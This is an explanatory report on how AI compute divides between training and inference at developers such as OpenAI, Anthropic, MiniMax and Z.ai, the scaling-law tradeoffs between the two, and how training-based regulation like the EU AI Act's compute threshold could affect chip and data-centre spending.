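# How AI regulation could change the split of compute between training and inference, and what that would do to chip and data-centre spending

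## Training, inference and how AI compute is divided today

AI systems run on specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. Nvidia makes most of these chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. Compute is the computing work the chips do, measured in arithmetic operations or in the number of chips in use. Developers use it for two broad purposes, training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. Inference runs the trained model, for example to answer a question someone types into ChatGPT.

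Some laws and proposals treat training and inference differently. A limit on training, or a delay before a model's release, affects one before the other. How much that changes chip orders and data-centre construction depends on how much compute the affected use takes up, whether developers can move the freed chips to other work, and what contracts they have already signed. Estimating the effect therefore starts with the current split, which is hard to establish because companies seldom publish it and much of the work behind a model is neither a large training run nor an answer to a customer.

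### What the chips do

A language model is a large set of numerical parameters. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A final training run, the run that produces the model a developer goes on to use or release, begins with pretraining. The chips feed trillions of tokens through the model, compare each prediction with the token that really came next, and work out for every parameter which small change would have improved the prediction. They make those changes and move on to the next batch. Pushing a token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to find the corrections costs about four more. That gives a rule of thumb:

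training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Many current models activate only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only the active ones count in the calculation. Thousands of chips share this work for weeks or months and constantly exchange their corrections to the model's parameters.

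Answering a user requires only the forward pass. The chips process the prompt, then generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The same model needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a thousand-token answer, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. But 45 billion such answers use as much compute as the training run, and a service with a billion users reaches that total after 45 answers per user.

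Reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, combines training and inference. The model receives a task, such as a programming problem with tests attached, and makes many separate attempts at it, called rollouts. A program or another model scores the rollouts, and the chips then adjust the parameters to make whatever led to the good ones more likely. Producing a rollout is mechanically the same as answering a user, because the model runs only forward passes and generates one token at a time, but the purpose is training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a chip reaches 15 to 35 percent of its peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, because inference uses the hardware less fully.

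Before a developer commits months of chip time to one design, its researchers train smaller models to compare data mixtures, architectures and learning methods. They repeat the tests at several sizes because a technique that helps a small model may not help a large one. They also use existing models to generate synthetic data, which is text for the next model to learn from. Generating this text is also inference in the mechanical sense.

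Development compute covers experiments, data generation, rollouts and final training runs. Most published estimates call it R&D compute. Customer inference is the compute used to answer paying or free users. Internal inference is the compute a developer uses to run models for its own work, such as coding, research and safety testing. Anthropic's 15-person custom-chip team, for instance, uses the company's Claude models for engineering and design, according to press reports cited in *Anthropic*, a profile by the company-research firm Sacra. Internal inference is hard to classify because when an engineer has a model write training code, the chips are doing inference but the accountants may well book the cost as research. None of the published splits for individual developers reports internal inference separately.

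### How many chips the leading developers use

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, publishes estimates of who uses the world's AI chips. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, so that it can add up chips of different makes and ages. The estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cover five developers at the end of 2025 and include the capacity they use for both development and inference.

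| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed it in electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chips. Data centres also use power for cooling, but Epoch AI gives 90 percent probability to the reading that the gigawatts cover computing equipment alone. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia sold, after a lag of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.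 An H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so the central power figure of 1.95 gigawatts, reached after small corrections, would run some 1.34 million H100s. But much of the fleet was newer, and a chip in Nvidia's GB200 servers does about 2.5 times the work of an H100 for about 1.4 times the power. Accounting for these newer chips raises the estimate to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s.

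OpenAI rents its chips, so Epoch AI also estimates the company's compute from its cloud spending, which was reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI converts that into a spending rate at the end of the year and divides by the going price of a chip-hour. The result is 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate based on power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power figure because it requires fewer assumptions.

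Anthropic has made no comparable disclosure of its power. Epoch AI estimates the company's compute at the end of 2024 from its cloud bill alone. Dividing a spending rate of about $3.58 billion a year by $1.95 per chip-hour and the 8,760 hours in a year gives 209,000 H100-equivalents. For 2025 Epoch AI relies mainly on a competitor's estimate, the 1.4 gigawatts given in an OpenAI memo to investors. About half of that power probably went to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that delivers roughly three quarters as much computing per watt as the rest of Anthropic's fleet, and the resulting estimate is 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI acknowledges that the memo gives Anthropic about three quarters of OpenAI's power, while Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Perhaps most of the growth came late in the year, or Amazon's and Google's chips were cheaper to rent.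 An Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic supports the higher, power-based estimate, since that site alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have the widest ranges because their parent companies own enormous fleets of chips and use much of that capacity for other things. All five estimates measure how much computing the chips could do, whether or not they are busy. One H100-equivalent is a theoretical peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

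### The split at OpenAI, Anthropic and two Chinese developers

Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between development and inference in 2025, and that development took the larger share in 2024. Epoch's earlier estimate, which Denain and Wu repeat, puts OpenAI's development compute at around $5 billion in 2024, when its reported cloud bill was $6.8 billion. If the two figures cover the same costs, development took nearly three quarters of the total. An even split of the $16.3 billion bill for 2025 would put development at about $8 billion. On these figures, development's share fell by about a third as compute shifted towards inference, but spending on development grew by more than half.

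The even split also depends on whose compute is counted. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and OpenAI's figures probably leave those chips out. Epoch AI estimates they could add up to 25 percent to OpenAI's fleet. All of that would be customer inference, so including the full 25 percent would turn an even split into about 60 percent inference and 40 percent development. The problem is smaller for Anthropic, which pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve Claude, so its bill probably includes them already.

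Epoch AI gives Anthropic's compute split in dollars, based on reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet. The reported figures for 2025 are $4.1 billion for training models, which Epoch AI treats as development compute, and a gross margin of 40 percent on revenue of $4.5 billion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, so that cost was the other 60 percent, or $2.7 billion. The two costs add up to $6.8 billion, the same as Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year. This match supports the split, but it would be stronger evidence if the numbers came from separate reporters. The inference figure also assumes that the whole cost of serving customers is compute. Anthropic paid its cloud partners about $360 million in shared revenue that year, and if some of that is included in the cost of serving customers, the true inference figure is a little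 lower.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish audited-style detail when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both use a much larger share of their compute for development.

| Developer and period | Development compute | Inference compute | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60 percent |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79 percent |
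| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95 percent |

The pattern probably reflects differences in sales more than in research habits. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million in that half-year and MiniMax $53 million in its nine months, and a company with few customers needs few chips to serve them. OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 differ in the same direction. This evidence suggests that a developer's inference share depends heavily on the size of its business, and that the industry has no standard ratio to converge on.

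### Why final training runs are a small part of development

Final training runs account for only a small part of what AI developers spend on development. Denain and Wu estimate the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. Public discussion of "training compute" usually refers to the final run, so it leaves out most development spending.

Their method goes from operations to money. They take the estimated FLOP for each released model, divide by the operations a chip really completes in an hour, and multiply by the hourly rent:

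cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves. At 25 percent utilisation and a rent of $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs around $22 million. Denain and Wu run this calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation and price, add up the costs of the models from the relevant year and compare the total with the development spending in the company's accounts.

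The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Each model has only one final training run, but working out what to put into it takes many attempts, some of which are large training runs themselves. Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier could skip part of this search by copying what already works, which would give final runs a higher share. MiniMax fits that idea, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's figure also depends on one uncertain number, the cost of its video model Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, its share drops to about 12 percent, close to that of the other two companies. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and Denain and Wu don't claim to settle it.

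Two features of the method affect how these percentages apply to a rule about training. First, they are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips waiting between jobs or idle after a failure, while a final run keeps them busy, so final runs make up a larger share of operations than of spending. Second, the estimates count final runs only for released models. A large model that a developer keeps for its own use would involve a final run under the definition above, but these figures put its cost in the remainder. Denain and Wu thought this made little difference for the models of 2025.

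Set against OpenAI's whole cloud bill for 2024, customers included, the final runs came to about 7 percent.

### Who uses the rest of the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that the five developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in operation, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were.

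The medians in Epoch AI's later table add up to 6.1 million. That is 38 percent of the 16 million on the group's reference assumption, so "under half" holds there. On the slower assumption it is 51 percent of the 12 million, and "under half" is about as likely to be wrong as right. OpenAI alone had around 10 to 15 percent of the world total.

Nobody has published a full breakdown of the remainder, but Google and Meta account for part of it. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and it says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that pay for Google's Gemini models. Meta owned roughly a tenth. Its recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements shown on Instagram and Facebook, used about half of its chips in mid-2025, by outside estimates. Epoch AI names other users, including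 smaller developers of language models, companies that run openly downloadable models, and developers of models for images, sound, biology and robotics. Much of this compute goes to inference, since a recommender system serves billions of requests a day, but these users also train models, and nobody has measured the proportion.

According to Epoch AI's *hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies in this group. These tenants decide whether to use the compute they rent for training or inference, so figures for what Microsoft or Amazon buys do not directly show the split between the two.

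### What the 2026 figures add

Spending has grown fast since those estimates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. The leading developers' share has therefore probably risen during 2026, and the "under half" finding may soon be out of date.

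Anthropic's preparations for a public share sale looked like the best chance of an official figure for the split between training and inference. The company published its filing in October 2026 and had reached *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) by November 17. Analysts have drawn from the filing a single cost line for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported that this cost was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Sacra gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter, based on the November amendment.

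In a press account, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. These add up to $12.1 billion, a third more than the filing's total, so they can't both be parts of it. The $9.7 billion may include research costs other than compute. If the $2.4 billion is right and consists entirely of compute, customer inference took 27 percent of the first-half total, down from 40 percent in 2025, while revenue grew fourteenfold over the year before. That would contradict what people assume about 2026. The evidence is too weak to use, so 2025 remains the last year with a workable split for Anthropic.

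The filing's revenue-to-compute ratio doesn't fill the gap either. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute. The compute figure also includes spending beyond customer requests, as Sacra points out, so the ratio is not a margin on serving customers. If a developer doubled its experiments, the ratio would fall even if the cost of an answer stayed the same.

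### Why industry figures put inference at two thirds or more

Industry commentary often puts inference at two thirds of AI compute or higher, compared with about half at OpenAI and 40 percent at Anthropic in the 2025 figures above. Most of the gap could come from what people count. The largest difference is that the figures above each cover one developer, while the industry estimates cover AI compute worldwide.

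Suppose the five developers use 38 percent of the world's AI compute and spend half of it on inference. For inference to reach two thirds worldwide, everyone else would need to spend about 77 percent of their compute on it. That is believable, because much of the remaining compute runs recommender systems and finished models for business customers. But nobody has measured that share, so the two-thirds figure is only a plausible guess for the world as a whole, and it does not describe any leading developer in 2025 well.

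A second source of confusion is whether compute is counted by purpose or by operation. A developer might use half of its compute to serve customers and half for development, with 40 percent of the development half going to rollouts and synthetic data. The 40 percent is illustrative, as no developer has published the real number. Inference would then take 50 percent of compute by purpose but 70 percent by operation, because generating a rollout and generating an answer are the same computation. A chip designer will naturally quote the 70 percent figure, since it describes what the hardware has to be good at. The 50 percent figure is the relevant one for a rule about training, unless the rule itself counts operations.

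Spending is an imperfect measure of how compute is divided, because some capacity costs more than the rest. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent a SpaceX data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of a second, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than twice its cloud bill for 2025, and Epoch AI suspects the price includes a large premium. If a developer rents expensive capacity at short notice to serve a rush of customers, inference takes a bigger share of its spending than of its chips. Capital spending, which goes into long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, is an even less reliable guide to present use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, part of it on leases and power contracts for future capacity.

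The split also looks different when measured in energy or operations. A chip waiting for the next experiment still costs rent but draws less power than a busy one, so experiments make up a smaller share of electricity use than of rental spending, and final runs a larger one. Chips that serve customers have to cover the busiest hour of the day and can sit partly idle at night unless the developer finds other work for them, so inference accounts for a larger share of reserved chips than of completed operations. Measuring output also changes the growth rate. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, because newer chips have improved faster at this kind of work than their peak speeds suggest. A forecaster who counts the tokens that agents produce could therefore see inference growing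 rapidly even if the division of chips had not changed.

The count of chips by purpose is the most useful measure for judging what regulation could shift. Suppose the five leading developers use 38 percent of the world's AI compute, put half of that into development, and use a tenth of their development compute for final training runs. Their development would then take about 19 percent of the world total, and their final runs about 2 percent. This rough estimate applies OpenAI's ratios to four other companies and assumes that shares of spending match shares of chips, so the figure for final runs could easily be 1 or 4 percent.

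## How developers choose between training compute and inference compute

A developer that wants better answers can train a better model or let its existing model compute for longer on each question. It can also use more compute in training so that each answer takes less compute to produce. Without regulation, these choices set the split between training and inference. They also determine how far a developer could replace one with the other if a rule made one scarce. Researchers have calculated which mix uses the least total compute under simple assumptions. They have also measured several of the rates at which one kind of compute can replace the other, mostly on tests of mathematics, science and coding.

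### Compute over a model's lifetime

Suppose a model has N parameters, its developer trains it on D tokens, and it processes T tokens for users before the developer retires it. Training takes about 6ND operations and inference about 2N per token, so

lifetime compute ≈ 6ND + 2NT

The ratio of training compute to inference compute is 3D/T, where D is the number of tokens the model was trained on and T is the number it has processed for users. The model's size cancels out, and the two amounts of compute are equal when T is three times D.

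In 2024, Ege Erdil compared training and inference compute in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company generated around 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, which takes as much compute as 30 trillion tokens of inference. Erdil asked whether it was more than a coincidence that the two amounts of compute were so close.

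The figure of 2N per token leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) includes attention and gives the compute per token as 2N + 2 × layers × attention width × context length. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and an attention width of 8,192, the extra term adds about 1 percent to the compute per token at a context length of 1,000 tokens and nearly doubles it at 100,000. The simple formula therefore understates the compute needed for long reasoning and coding sessions.

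### Why heavy use favours smaller models

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind looked for the best model that a fixed training budget could buy. They described a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, as

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains at any scale, and the other two terms shrink as the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) grow. The resulting Chinchilla rule, named after the model trained to test it, is to increase N and D together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, the best model size grows with the square root of the training compute, so a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model that needs 10 times as much compute per token to run.

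The Chinchilla rule ignores that running cost. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, reversed the problem: they fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that minimise lifetime compute. Setting the derivative of 6ND + 2NT to zero along a line of constant loss gives the condition

(αA/N^α) ÷ (βB/D^β) = 1 + T/(3D)

The left side compares how much the loss falls after a 1 percent increase in parameters and after a 1 percent increase in data. With no users, T is zero and the two effects should be equal, which is the Chinchilla solution. Each extra parameter increases the compute needed for every token the model serves, so as T grows, the developer should train a smaller model on more data.

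Sardana and colleagues solve numerically for model size (N) and training tokens (D). In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more data reaches the same quality and saves 17 percent of lifetime compute. The smaller model cuts serving compute from about 5.2 × 10^22 to 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP but adds about 0.7 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, so training's share of the total rises from roughly half to two thirds. The saving grows as the model serves more tokens. At 10 trillion served tokens, a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data can replace a 30-billion-parameter model and save 28 percent of lifetime compute.

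Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters to check whether small models keep improving this far beyond the usual ratio. Their smallest model's loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts, so the savings estimated above are probably somewhat too high.

Developers do train small models this way. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists 29 tokens per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and 286 for the 7-billion version. Meta trained both on the same 2 trillion tokens. Llama 3's 70-billion version reached 214 in 2024. Counting only active parameters, the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 reached 400 and 484. The ratio has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Anyone can download and run all of these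 models, so their developers may have considered other people's inference bills as well as their own. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their ratios.

The developer also has to forecast T before training starts. A developer that overtrains a model because it expects two years of heavy use, then replaces it after six months, has wasted some of the extra training.

### The cheapest mix when extra inference improves answers

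Sardana and colleagues assume that the number of tokens is given and that training alone determines a model's quality. With inference scaling, a developer can instead get better answers from a fixed model by letting it compute for longer. Reasoning models do this by writing out many intermediate steps before they answer. In repeated sampling, a model makes many attempts at the same problem and a person or program picks a good one.

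A power law is a simple way to describe the exchange:

quality = X^a × Y^b

Here X is training compute, Y is inference compute, and the exponents a and b measure how strongly quality responds to each. One more unit of training compute adds a × quality ÷ X, and one more unit of inference compute adds b × quality ÷ Y. If training adds more, the developer can move some compute from inference to training and reach the same quality with a smaller total. No such saving is left when the two are equal, which means that

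X ÷ Y = a ÷ b

Training's share of the total is then a/(a + b).

Erdil derives this result from the rate at which training compute can replace inference compute. If ten times more training makes up for ten times less inference, a equals b. A developer using 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference can then switch to 10 of each, keep the same quality and cut its total from 101 to 20. If ten times more training makes up for a hundred times less inference, a is twice b, and the best split of 300 units is 200 for training and 100 for inference. For one use to take ten times as much compute as the other, a tenfold increase in one would have to make up for cutting the other by a factor of 10 billion. Nobody has measured anything so lopsided, so Erdil expected the two shares to be of similar size. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses equal exponents, so that doubling training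 makes up for halving inference.

In this model, inference's share does not rise as the number of users grows. With equal exponents, a developer that must handle a hundred times as many tasks at the same quality should use ten times as much of both kinds of compute. It trains a better AI model and uses a tenth as much inference on each task. Prices do not change how the money is divided either. If inference operations become half as expensive, the developer buys twice as many and spends the same amount.

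Both results assume that developers can still trade training compute against inference compute. A developer that already uses the smallest model that works, trained on as much data as it can get, can meet further demand only by using more inference compute. Erdil considered this the most likely way for his conclusion to fail. He also mentioned tighter memory limits in inference, the advantage of paying for compute later, when it is cheaper, and the difficulty of forecasting demand.

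The prediction of an even split also depends on what counts as "training compute". OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 is only weak support, because it compares inference with all development, including experiments. Final training runs took only about 7 percent of the company's 2024 cloud bill, while inference took roughly a quarter. Experiments could count as training compute because they also improve the model, but then the exchange rate between training and inference compute would have to reflect the return on research, and the rates published so far come from final runs.

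Developers also choose quality with an eye to profit. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a firm without competitors that picks N, D and T together. A better model lets it charge more per token, and selling more tokens lowers the price it can get. Its profit is

T × price − (6ND + 2NT)/h

where h is the number of operations a dollar buys. As long as the firm can get more data, cheaper hardware leads it to train larger models on more of it. Once data runs out, the best model size depends on the data rather than on h, and training spending falls as hardware gets cheaper. The ratio of training to inference is still 3D/T, so with D stuck it depends only on how many tokens the firm sells.

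Hao and Merrill find that training spending has recently grown too fast to maximise profit if the price users will pay rises only with the logarithm of quality. The growth makes sense if that price rises almost in proportion to quality. Their model leaves out inference scaling and competitive pressure, either of which could change the result.

### Measured exchange rates

Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, was the first broad survey of how far training and inference compute can substitute for each other. Across five techniques, it found that developers could usually cut training compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more compute for each inference. Cutting inference compute tenfold took 10 to 100 times more training compute. The range was widest in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can easily check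 answers. There, using 100,000 to a million times more inference compute could reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Most of this evidence predates reasoning models, and some of it comes from board games.

For reasoning models, much of the evidence comes from charts that OpenAI published. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (late 2025) compares two of them for o1, the company's first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later o3 model fits the pattern, as it had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. For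 pretraining, Ord relies on older work and guesses that a 100-fold increase improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates that matching the gain from reasoning would have taken about ten times as much pretraining compute, within a range of 1 to 100 times. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning training and longer computation at inference contributed about equally, each equivalent to roughly a threefold increase in pretraining compute. With the longer computation, the model produced 10 to 20 times as much output. The comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is its predecessor with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

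Putting these rates into the formula gives the share of compute that training would take at the cheapest mix.

| Evidence | Exchange | Training share |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, replacing training | 10× training for 10–100× inference | 50–67 percent |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, replacing inference | 10–100× training for 10× inference | 33–50 percent |
| Ord, pretraining | 100× training for 1,000× inference | 60 percent |
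| Ord, reinforcement learning | 10,000× training for 100× inference | 33 percent |
| Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 3× pretraining for 10–20× output tokens | 67–72 percent |

All of these shares lie between a third and three quarters, which supports Erdil's claim that neither use should dwarf the other. They are too imprecise to show whether a developer should spend 40 or 60 percent on inference.

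Ord's two rates also fit into one formula with three inputs, which makes the cheapest mix 50 percent pretraining, 17 percent reinforcement learning and 33 percent inference. The first reasoning models used far less reinforcement learning than that. It added perhaps 1 percent to the cost of pretraining, so developers could scale it up greatly at little expense. This helps explain why, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's final training run shrank from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 while its total development compute probably grew. Scaling up reinforcement learning stops being cheap once it costs as much as pretraining, because another tenfold increase then multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025.

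Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, argues that the evidence on reinforcement learning is thin. That evidence consists of slopes read off a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis, and in a separate, smaller-scale comparison, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope. If reinforcement learning were twice as effective as Ord estimates, its share in the three-input mix would rise to 29 percent, but inference would fall only from 33 to 29 percent. The dispute therefore affects the division of compute within training more than the split between training and inference.

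Controlled experiments avoid the problem of reading charts, but they use much smaller models. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large model answer the same prompts with its reasoning switched on and then off. They then trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on either the answers with reasoning or the plain answers. At equal size, the reasoning models usually scored higher. On open-ended mathematics, a reasoning model of 3 billion parameters slightly outscored a plain model of 14 billion. But the reasoning models wrote answers 7 to 15 times as long. At equal compute, a larger plain model was usually as good or better, and reasoning did better only on open-ended tasks, in models of at least 7 billion parameters. The reasoning models closed the gap as size increased, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

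Repeated sampling strengthens the case for small models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, gave every model the same inference budget, so smaller ones could make more attempts. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a heavily overtrained model with 37 million parameters got 27 attempts and succeeded 50 percent of the time. The best model trained by the Chinchilla rule had 455 million parameters, got about two attempts and succeeded 27 percent of the time. The smaller models still did better after further training on specific tasks. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters. The score also counts a success if any attempt is right, which is useful only if someone can tell which attempt that is.

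### Where more inference stops helping

Extra compute at inference cannot supply a fact the model never learned, so Villalobos and Atkinson left tasks that need specific knowledge out of their general estimate. In Epoch AI's comparison, about a tenth of benchmarks showed essentially no gain from reasoning. Reasoning models were barely better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction, but far better at competition mathematics. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with answers that are easy to check, so the share of real work that gains little may well be higher than a tenth.

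When answers are hard to check, a developer can generate a thousand attempts and still not know which one to use. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical case in which a scoring model picks the best attempt. In this case, extra compute helps more in inference than in training if the scores are good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. In Boizard and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning for wrong answers was 1.5 to 2 times as long as for right ones. Cutting off the long attempts saved compute but reduced accuracy as much as switching to a model that uses less compute.

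*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a February 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, separates two reasons for using more tokens. The first is that a bigger job takes more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours, and the cost relative to human work stays about the same. The second is that, beyond the range of tasks a model can handle well, each further improvement takes more and more inference. Only the second substitutes for training a better model, so a developer whose token use doubles because customers hand over longer coding jobs has not traded training for inference.

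Training also affects how much inference is worth using. Ord finds that reinforcement learning let Claude 3.7 Sonnet make good use of reasoning roughly 30 times as long as its predecessor's. An older model given 30 times as many tokens would not have gained as much. The two kinds of compute are therefore partly complements, and a power law with fixed exponents overstates how far a developer could replace training with inference.

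### Distillation and falling inference prices

Distillation is training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The large model, or teacher, answers many prompts, often with its reasoning written out, and the developer trains the small model, or student, to produce the same text. On multiple-choice tests in Boizard and colleagues' experiment, a 14-billion-parameter student scored within about five points of a teacher about 17 times its size. The developer pays for training the teacher, generating the examples and training the student, all of which count as development compute, but each answer to a customer then costs less. Like overtraining, distillation uses more compute in development to reduce the compute needed to serve customers, but it requires a strong model to start from.

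Epoch AI expects that a model below some size cannot be a good general agent, however well its developer distils it. Distilled models also seem more brittle in use than their benchmark scores suggest.

Distillation, along with better chips and software, has made a given level of performance much cheaper over time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and Epoch AI arrives at about the same rate. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens for the same result, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* reports much steeper declines, by factors of 9 to 900 a year, but these are for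 the price per token and don't reflect how many more tokens a reasoning model uses.

Under the power law, cheaper inference does not change how developers split spending between training and inference, because they buy more inference as its price falls. If the two are harder to substitute for each other than the power law assumes, as the evidence on reinforcement learning suggests, cheaper inference should reduce inference's share of spending at a given quality and volume of work. If they are easier to substitute, that share should rise.

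Growth in use may matter more than either effect. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Some of this demand comes from the developers themselves. Epoch AI estimated in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was doubling roughly every month. A developer can offset part of this growth with smaller, better-trained models, as the lifetime formula implies. Once its models can't usefully get much smaller, nearly all further growth in use adds to inference compute.

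## How laws and proposals separate training from inference

Because developers can partly replace training with inference, a rule's effect depends on which one it restricts. Current laws place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train, but they do not limit how much compute developers can use for training. Stronger rules exist only as proposals. Some would forbid training above a cap, others would limit the size or speed of chip clusters, and a few would control how a developer uses a finished model.

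### Training thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would fall just short. Developers above the threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The Act allows the threshold to be updated but sets no formula for doing so, while the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

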